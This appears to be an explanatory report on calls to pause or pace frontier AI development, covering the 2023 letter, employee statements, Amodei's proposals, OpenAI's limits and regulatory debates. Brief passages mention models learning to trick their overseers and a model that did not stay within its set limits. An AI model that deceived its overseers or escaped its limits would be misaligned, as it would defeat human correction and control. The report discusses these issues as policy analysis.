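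Altman said that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports that he told a US Senate hearing on 16 May that the company had no plans to start within the next six months. If that was true and the plans held, OpenAI did not start training its next flagship model until at least mid-November, a longer wait than the institute had asked for. But OpenAI waited for its own reasons and made no commitment, and outsiders could not verify that it had waited.

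At MIT, Altman also said that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" that raised "all sorts of safety issues" the letter had left out. The company had recently announced plugins, which let GPT-4 run code and take actions for a user. A company could have followed the letter exactly and continued this kind of work. Altman was right that this was a flaw in the letter. It also suggests that the institute had asked for too little, since by his own account OpenAI was already creating new safety problems without training a stronger model.

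### After six months

The six months were over by late September, and nobody has shown that any company paused because of the letter. Google was meanwhile developing Gemini, which The Decoder expected to become Google's most powerful system. Gizmodo (2023) wrote that the pause had been "more like a firing gun", with Meta and Amazon investing heavily in AI. The institute reported no success, though it had every reason to publicise one. A year after the letter, its executive director wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and that "If anything they have sped up" (Aguirre, 2024).

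Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not stopped because competition had locked them in a "race to the bottom". He also told Semafor that he had never expected an immediate pause, and that his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. This is believable, even though organisers of a failed campaign have an obvious motive to say it afterwards, because the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed that spring had said much the same about their own hopes. But it means the institute made a demand that its president did not expect anyone to meet, so he already accepted the point of critics who called it unrealistic.

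In September, Hoffman told Axios that the letter's organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Yet at least one prominent campaigner kept his standing with a developer. Hendrycks, whose centre had published the May statement, became an adviser to xAI. According to Gizmodo, he took a salary of one dollar so that he would have no incentive to hold back criticism.

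### What governments did

Some of the government action that people associate with the letters had begun before them. The EU was already negotiating its AI Act when the March letter came out, and the British government published its plans for regulating AI on 29 March, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted. The letters may still have influenced the outcome. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) says the institute helped to shape the EU law "through years of dedicated policy work", which refers to its lobbying rather than to the letters.

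Later, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies, and President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. At a summit in Britain in November, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, promising to cooperate on safe AI. A year after the letter, Aguirre listed the order, the declaration and the EU law, but did not say that the letter had caused them. Tegmark went further, crediting the letter with starting a conversation that led to Senate hearings.

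The order of events doesn't show whether Aguirre was right. ChatGPT had reached the public only a few months earlier, and GPT-4 was brand new. Those two products had prompted the letter, and they gave legislators plenty of reason to hold hearings without it. Better evidence that the letters influenced a government measure would be an official saying they changed the plan, or a measure that copied something distinctive from them. Their most distinctive proposal was a halt in training above a fixed level, and none of the measures Aguirre listed contains one.

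The letters more plausibly changed what officials talked about. Yudkowsky's essay came up at a White House press briefing within days, according to a comment under the forum copy, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*. *Big bang, low bar*, a later essay on how to assess existential risks from AI, points out that by the time of the British summit on frontier AI, people in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament had discussed whether AI threatens human existence. Aguirre told Axios before the summit that it was the best hope for "slowing down" development, though he dismissed the companies' voluntary commitments as "not nearly up to the task".

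### What the public thought

Tegmark also saw the letter's effect in opinion polls. He told Semafor in September that a new poll had again found two-thirds of Americans in favour of "some kind of pause". He did not name the pollster or give the wording of the question, which matters a great deal with a phrase so broad. Someone who would accept a six-month delay to the next chatbot might oppose an open-ended ban on research, and a question that mentions a letter from leading experts may get more support than one that doesn't. A single poll also can't show that the letter changed anyone's mind, because people might have given the same answer in February, before the letter was published. The figure is consistent with the unease that Axios said voters were expressing to pollsters, but it is poor evidence of support for what the institute proposed.

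### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The complaint about distraction continued after the pause debate. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords later said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though its committee would not rule out a catastrophe.

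Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested part of this claim, that reading about catastrophe makes people worry less about present harms (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 other Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across topics.

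Participants then rated various outcomes. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each one, in May how likely it was within ten years and how large its impact would be, and in June all three. If the distraction theory is right, people who have just read about extinction should give lower ratings to present harms.

In February, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and ratings of its capability to cause present harm by 0.18 points. In June, the effect on existential harm ratings was similar, at 0.25 points, but the effect on present harm ratings fell to 0.12 points and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

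One result did suggest that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. In May, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of significance after the correction (an adjusted P value of 0.051). In the larger June experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A rough calculation from the published June figures gives a likely range from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so the headlines probably don't generally cause a drop as large as the one in May. Participants in June also rated present harms as clearly more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

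Hoes and Gilardi's findings therefore make it hard to argue that ordinary readers forget about bias or lost jobs when they hear about extinction. But participants could rate themselves very worried about both, whereas a regulator with a small staff or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose which risks to work on. Participants also read a handful of headlines in one sitting, and the press had covered the letters heavily over the previous year, so even the control group had probably heard the warnings before.

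*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, takes a similar view. It treats the findings as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had complained mainly about companies, institutions and the press, so these experiments on individuals have little bearing on their argument.

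### Later verdicts

The organisers became less hopeful about companies and more hopeful about law. Aguirre concluded in 2024 that developers had shown they were committed mainly to speed and competitive advantage, and that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside". He noted that even the more careful companies planned to keep experimenting and to consider a pause only once a model proved clearly dangerous. In its report on 2024, the Future of Life Institute said that events had confirmed its warnings about voluntary commitments.

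Some critics have not softened. When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June 2026, the Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, looked back at the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and observed that "humans are still around" (*Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause*, 2026). That is a weak argument, because the institute had warned about systems more powerful than GPT-4 and had not predicted extinction within three years. And if a danger has, say, a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, people will most likely survive it.

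The group's argument about enforcement is much better. An effective moratorium would need every government and every AI company to take part, and each would gain by cheating while the others held back. Even if inspectors caught a large state breaking the agreement, the governments that complied couldn't make it stop. The group thinks research into verification won't solve this, because the hard part is getting rival states to commit. The argument is stronger against a long pause than against the one proposed in 2023, when, according to the institute, only a handful of companies could have trained a model beyond GPT-4. It has also grown stronger as more companies and countries have learned to build such models.

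In July 2026 the institute published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, in which outside reviewers grade the companies. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The reviewers said that those three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute is not neutral, having campaigned for a pause since 2023, but anyone can check that finding by comparing the companies' old and new policies.

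## What have people inside the companies asked for since, and did the companies slow down?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which was much shorter than its 2023 letter and went further. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not, so most signatories were again asking other people to stop. In 2026 the calls came from people inside the companies. They asked for less than a ban, and some of them could have done what they were asking for.

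### Tools for slowing down

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement to the US government. They wrote that their employers believe AI research may soon be largely automated, and that progress could then speed up until nobody could understand or control the results. Society might need more time, they wrote, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no way to slow everyone down together. They asked the government to support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

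Granting that request would not by itself slow anyone down. The employees didn't name the tools, but the problems with the 2023 letter suggest that some are missing, such as an agreed measure of a model's power and a way for rivals to check on one another. Critics said in 2023 that nobody could enforce a pause. The employees in effect accepted this and asked the government to start working on the problem.

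The commentator thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the letter's wording won it many signatures. It distinguished preparing to slow down from slowing down now, used "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and did not spell out the threat to human existence. People could therefore sign without believing it was time to act. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to coordinate to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one, so he might well not have signed a demand for an immediate pause.

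A call to slow down at once might also have lost the support of the signatories' employers. OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and Anthropic supported the statement outright. It is much easier for employees to sign when their employer agrees. Nobody knows how many of the same people would have signed the stronger call, so it is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that the milder wording added signatures.

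Some of the press missed the distinction. CNN's Gold wrote in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. Altman himself came closer to saying that in a podcast on the day the statement appeared, when he said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

### Who signed in July

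On the first day, 1,134 AI staff signed a statement asking the US for a way to pace AI (Stan 2026). The statement's page showed 1,171 signatures a day later, and the latest figure, from thezvi at about the same time, is 1,224. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Amodei is the only chief executive among the first twenty people listed.

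Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, compared the signatures at three companies with the number of staff each had on LinkedIn that day.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are rough. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for company names, so he may have double-counted people who also left a comment. He also seems to have divided signatures from all of Google by the staff of DeepMind alone, since Google employs far more than 10,219 people. The true share for either would be lower. The staff totals also include salespeople and lawyers, whom the organisers may never have approached. Thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known names signed.

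The other 96 per cent did not necessarily disagree. But nearly half of the signatures came from one company whose chief executive had signed, so they are not a thousand independent opinions. A substantial number came from Meta, which declined to comment to CNN. thezvi noted that staff of xAI, Musk's AI company and by then part of SpaceX, were conspicuously missing.

The July statement is still better evidence of what people close to the models believe than the March 2023 letter. Hardly any of the 2023 signatories could have trained a model stronger than GPT-4, whereas many of the July signatories were doing that sort of work when they signed.

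### Amodei's first essay

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a more capable swarm of agents might do.

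Amodei also said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, so studying their dangers would have been like trying to learn human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". He argued that researchers can now learn a great deal from the models they have. If they had an extra year or two to work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend) before models reached critical levels of capability, he argued, they could greatly reduce the risk.

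That is a good reason to think alignment researchers would use a pause better now than they would have in 2023. It is a weaker answer to the Future of Life Institute, which wanted the time mostly for audits, regulators and shared safety standards. People could have worked on those without a more capable model to study, and the employees who signed in July were still asking for some of them.

Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but limits on the pace of progress would need an agreement among companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments. Authoritarian governments, above all China's, would eventually have to join as far as possible. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he considered a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological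 weapons, the most feasible agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk and Hassabis supported the call. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. But TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the supporters had named a model that would be delayed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

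### Five principles for a law

By November some of Anthropic's old allies had turned against it. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety said publicly that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Days later, as the company's shares began trading on 19 November, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Jacob Coxon, the safety researcher who had resigned in September, spoke to them.

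Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, was addressed mainly to Congress. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) set out the five principles on which he wants a federal law to rest:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and they report serious incidents publicly.
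2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models. A regulator can block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it lets a significantly more capable new model contribute to research on future models.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

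The waiting period is the newest idea, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, thinks Amodei is the first head of a frontier developer to propose a legal limit of this kind. Amodei says AI cannot yet build its own successor without people but may be able to before long, and he calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let that happen. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that he likens the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. People could use the wait to study the new model before it helped build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend it.

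The mathematician Olle Häggström assumes that AI needs six more generations to reach a decisive level of capability once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would then add 12 weeks in total. The legal wait would add 12 to 18 months, which approaches the year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Both figures are upper limits, because the previous model could continue the research during each wait. A company might also avoid the legal wait by improving its models in many steps too small to count as "significant", so Congress would have to solve the measurement problem that the Future of Life Institute left open in 2023.

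Häggström compares the companies to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car. He had likened Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but after reading the new essay he changed the lower speed to 85. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, also thinks the proposed waits are too short. He said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

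Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to the thresholds, arguing that regulators cannot judge models case by case because nobody can reliably tell what a model may do in future. Companies might then continue dangerously with official approval, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). This is a serious problem for the plan, since the power to block a dangerous model is useful only if someone can recognise one. It is less of a problem for the waiting period, which would apply to every significantly stronger model, however safe it looked.

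Amodei still calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but the regulator he proposes could stop a company from training a particular model. The company could resume once it met the standard, and its competitors could carry on in the meantime. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. The question is useful because such a pause would remove the first of his three reasons against pausing, that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He would have to argue from the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

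### OpenAI's limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay came out, Altman and Brockman published a memo proposing that developers raise the limits on superintelligence as safety techniques and people's abilities improve. To pass the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its model is doing.

Their proposed measure is perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next in a text. If it gave each word that actually came next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. In general, perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A better model has a lower score, but the score also depends on the test text and on how the model divides words into pieces.

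Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki, who presented the idea on 22 November, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has promised to publish its scores, but outsiders cannot check them because the company calculates them with internal code. Altman complained in 2023 that the pause letter overlooked the dangers of building new products on top of GPT-4. A limit based on perplexity alone would have a similar gap, which is presumably why Altman and Brockman want to use it alongside other tests.

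Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. The larger disagreement is about authority. Amodei wants a law and a regulator able to enforce it, while Altman and Brockman want developers to share standards and give governments no particular role. The two write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, but they don't say who would decide that OpenAI had reached the point where it faced that choice.

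### What the companies held back

OpenAI had begun to hold work back before either of Amodei's essays. In August it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until the 28th. Altman and Brockman write in their memo that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, but they don't say for how long. At the end of that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. OpenAI also put off its stock market listing, saying it would not go public in 2026 while its safety work continued.

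These were real delays, but the company started rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between the August and September pauses. It also paused mostly in response to trouble with its own models. Amodei's proposal is more demanding, because it would make every company wait whether or not anything had gone wrong.

Anthropic's August measures were also reactive. It stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The steps Amodei announced in November differed because, by his account, no incident had prompted the delay to the next model.

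| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the model from theft and improve its alignment | Smaller research runs |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters for misuse improve | To catch misuse more reliably | Sales of existing models |
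| Use of each new frontier model in research on more capable ones | 14 days after training | To take a first step towards a limit on self-improvement | Safety and security research, once the model is cleared for internal use |

Anthropic's delay in pretraining affects a model that customers would not have seen for months, and Amodei acknowledges that the smaller research runs will make up some of the lost time. The hold on general releases affects customers sooner, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, says that it delayed some launches. Yet Anthropic had released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions both the updates and the pause but not which came first.

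Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since nobody else saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. The essay also provides some of the best evidence that Anthropic did postpone something. In its prospectus of 26 October, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to guard against theft. False statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so this deserves more trust than a blog post. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had already made the decision and listed it among the risks to its business, so Amodei was not announcing a new sacrifice on 30 November.

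A six-week delay is less of a disadvantage if rivals are delayed too, and OpenAI had just lost time of its own. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) thought the essay described other sacrifices besides the delay, particularly moving researchers to safety work. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that make its models more capable, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A hundred people is under 2 per cent of the staff Trask counted in July, but their absence will matter more because they are coming from the teams that build the models.

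The 14-day wait is a much smaller step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic may lengthen it. For now, it is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Anthropic wants the law to impose on everyone. Anthropic also has to decide for itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. This will not always be clear, because some new alignment methods also make a model more useful. The rule came only weeks after Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research enough to meet its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

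Google does not seem to have slowed down. Hassabis had supported the September call, but Freedom Bunker counted four releases in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in Gemini's abilities. Google may have tested every model thoroughly, but its releases support the July signatories' point about competition. Anthropic and OpenAI were losing weeks to a rival of similar strength, and neither could make it wait.

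The delays also didn't satisfy everyone who worked on the models. At the end of November, Common Dreams reported that employees in the industry were still issuing warnings because they feared that the newest models were becoming too powerful to control and were learning to trick the people overseeing them.

### The answer from Washington

Within days of the September call, Axios reported, President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vice-President JD Vance found it "a little bit weird" that companies were begging for regulation and suspected "a bit of a Trojan horse". David Sacks, too, accused the leading developers of seeking protection from competition.

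On 29 September Trump did accept a voluntary arrangement, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board to oversee safety. Amodei says the accord encourages steps similar to his own commitment on evaluators. No court can enforce it, however, which leaves the companies to police themselves. On the day he signed, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. Amodei's November plan would add compulsory testing, a regulator that could say no, and rules for models that a company uses only internally.

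In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Sanders said that a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator. Unlike the pause proposed in March 2023, this one has a condition for ending. But it would bind American developers, so it doesn't directly address Amodei's worry that an authoritarian state would develop powerful AI first. The sponsors would also have to explain how to tell, before training a model, whether it would surpass people.

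People who dislike regulation were also unhappy with Amodei's second essay. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative *National Review*, Terry (2026) wrote that his proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. A regulator with the power to halt a training run could misuse it or bow to political pressure. That is a reason to limit its powers and let courts review its decisions, but companies that judge their own models also face pressure.

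The most damaging criticism of Anthropic came from Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, who agreed with much of Amodei's essay. He said that Anthropic's lobbyists had supported only one federal bill, a draft written by the industry in October. It would have overridden some state AI laws and prevented the government from blocking a dangerous model unless catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei's essay asks for nearly the opposite on both points. Bullock has heard that people at Anthropic regard the draft as a mistake, but he doesn't believe them. If he has described the bill correctly, Anthropic's support for it is stronger evidence of what the company wanted in October than an essay its chief executive wrote a month later, although the company may have changed its mind. Amodei now promises to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock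 suggests that someone write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic publicly supports it. According to The Business Times, sweeping Democratic victories in the midterms have made Congress more likely to pass safety legislation, so Anthropic may soon have to decide whether to support such a bill.

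## Do companies gain from saying their products are dangerous?

Sceptics have explained the AI companies' warnings as advertising for a powerful product, as an argument for rules that only large firms can afford, and as a distraction from the harm AI already does. If one of these explanations is right, it should show in how the companies advertise, what they lobby for and what they tell investors. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made it easier to check what investors are told, because a company that sells shares to the public must describe its risks in a prospectus and is legally liable for what it writes there.

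### Danger as advertising

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that the most valuable companies in history have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could kill everyone. On his argument, a technology that can end civilisation can also handle routine tasks such as work emails. He thinks Amodei's and Coxon's warnings help to sell AI whether or not they intend it, but he doesn't accuse either of them of lying.

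Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in much the same way. It acknowledged that he might be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade", because Anthropic had updated its chatbot, Claude, on the same day. The coincidence means little, since an essay published on almost any date would appear close to some Anthropic product news. The company has told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

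If danger attracts customers, AI companies should use it in their advertisements, but they apparently prefer other themes. Serazio has studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. He describes advertisements in which AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. These findings don't refute his theory, because he thinks such commercials have to make an artificial thing feel authentic enough for people to let it into their lives, which is a different job from making it seem powerful.

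If warning of danger helped companies sell AI, we would also expect their rivals to do it. Yet executives from Google and Microsoft signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and none from Meta did. Yann LeCun, who now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

The explanation is more convincing for recruiting staff than for winning customers. The State of AI, an online publication, argues that Anthropic's willingness to name the danger set it apart from OpenAI and became part of its brand. It also attracted Coxon, who joined the company in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. Skilled researchers are scarce, so attracting them is a commercial advantage. They come for Anthropic's promise to be careful, which appeals more the more dangerous people think AI is. Anthropic can therefore gain from a warning about AI in general even if nobody finds the danger attractive.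 A company with a worse reputation for safety would gain much less from the same warning.

Amodei has answered the charge of "safety theater" by saying that people can already verify some of his company's claims, while others depend on what happens in the future (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). That is a fair answer to someone who doubts the claims, but it doesn't explain to someone who accepts them why the company repeats them so often.

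### Rules that only large firms can afford

David Sacks has argued for the second explanation since at least May 2025. On a podcast that month, he accepted that job losses and loss of control over AI were legitimate worries, but said that Anthropic was exaggerating them far beyond the evidence and that he suspected "an agenda". By October he was accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker, whose unsigned account clearly takes his side. In August 2026 he called a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. He predicted that models would wait, perhaps for years, for approval while China won.

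His charge makes economic sense. Suppose a new law costs every AI developer $10 million a year in lawyers and audits. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), so the expense would barely affect it. A start-up with $5 million in the bank would close. A company that wanted protection from competition should therefore support rules with high fixed costs and oppose any exemption for small firms.

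Anthropic replies that the laws it has supported exempt small developers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes compulsory outside testing only for models that use more than a set amount of computing power. Testers would look at four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Under these rules, the queue Sacks describes would apply to the companies he accuses of wanting it.

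A narrower version of his argument can still hold. A threshold based on computing power would start to apply to a small company just as it tried to become a large one, so the company would have to pay for tests and tight security before it had a large company's revenue. But the extra expense would probably be modest compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

A speed limit on AI development could also suit whichever company was ahead when it took effect, since rivals would find it harder to catch up. This seems a more plausible selfish motive for Amodei's recent proposals than fear of start-ups. But Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue, so a leader that slowed the whole field would also give up some of its own growth.

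### What the companies lobbied for

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. A month later TIME reported, from documents it had obtained, that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials in 2022 to weaken the EU's AI Act. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it for high-risk purposes. The Act places much heavier duties on systems classed as high-risk.

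In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train. Very few start-ups could have reached that threshold, so the bill would have done little to keep small competitors out. It would, however, have bound the companies whose leaders had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. OpenAI opposed it, saying such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments that limited the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

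SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires less. Companies have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and, in early 2026, a similar law in Illinois. OpenAI instead asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had already signed up to comparable federal or European commitments.

Amodei attributes Anthropic's preference for transparency laws to uncertainty in 2023 and 2024 about exactly what form the risks would take, when a stricter law might have burdened companies while missing the real dangers. He may be right, but Anthropic was already publishing much of what the transparency laws required, so it could support them without changing much. It would probably have made the same choice whether it was sincere or calculating.

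By 2026 leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were funding opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had backed Leading the Future, a political fund set up in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state regulation of AI. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for his proposals on testing and jobs. This opposing spending makes it less likely that the large developers had a common plan to use regulation to protect themselves.

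Sacks had better grounds for criticism in the draft federal bill that, according to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, Anthropic's lobbyists had supported in October. After Amodei published his essay on 30 November, Sacks asked whether Amodei was unaware of what his own lobbyists had been pushing for, and said the regulatory capture "could not be more obvious". But the draft, as Bullock describes it, would have weakened regulation. That can be a form of capture, but public warnings of catastrophe would hinder it, because they give lawmakers a reason to make the law strong. The draft therefore supports a charge of hypocrisy against Anthropic better than it supports Sacks's explanation of why Amodei gives the warnings.

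### Distraction from present harms

Amodei also talks about the harms people already complain about, which doesn't fit very well with the suspicion that company leaders warn of extinction to distract from them. He has said repeatedly that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In his *Policy on the AI Exponential*, one of the five main topics is jobs and taxes, and another is surveillance and civil liberties. He suggests insurance for workers who have to take a lower-paid job, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and, if job losses prove large and permanent, a basic income that governments could fund partly by taxing "relevant companies".

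He says AI companies should pay for any rise in energy prices they cause, and that Anthropic has promised to do so. But he is more dismissive of public hostility to data centres, which he regards as "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties". People who live near a data centre may think their objection is to the data centre itself.

Anthropic also names present harms in its prospectus. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), the company admits that nobody fully understands how regular use of its product affects "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior", and that the risks to children may be particularly acute. Disclosure rules gave it little choice, so the admission doesn't prove candour. A better test would be whether companies that warn of extinction fight harder than other technology firms against laws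 on present harms such as copyright infringement. The 2024 experiments with news headlines tested whether such warnings distract readers, so they can't show whether companies intend them to.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that all three explanations are "clearly false". His reasons were that experts without company ties are just as worried, that the executives were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

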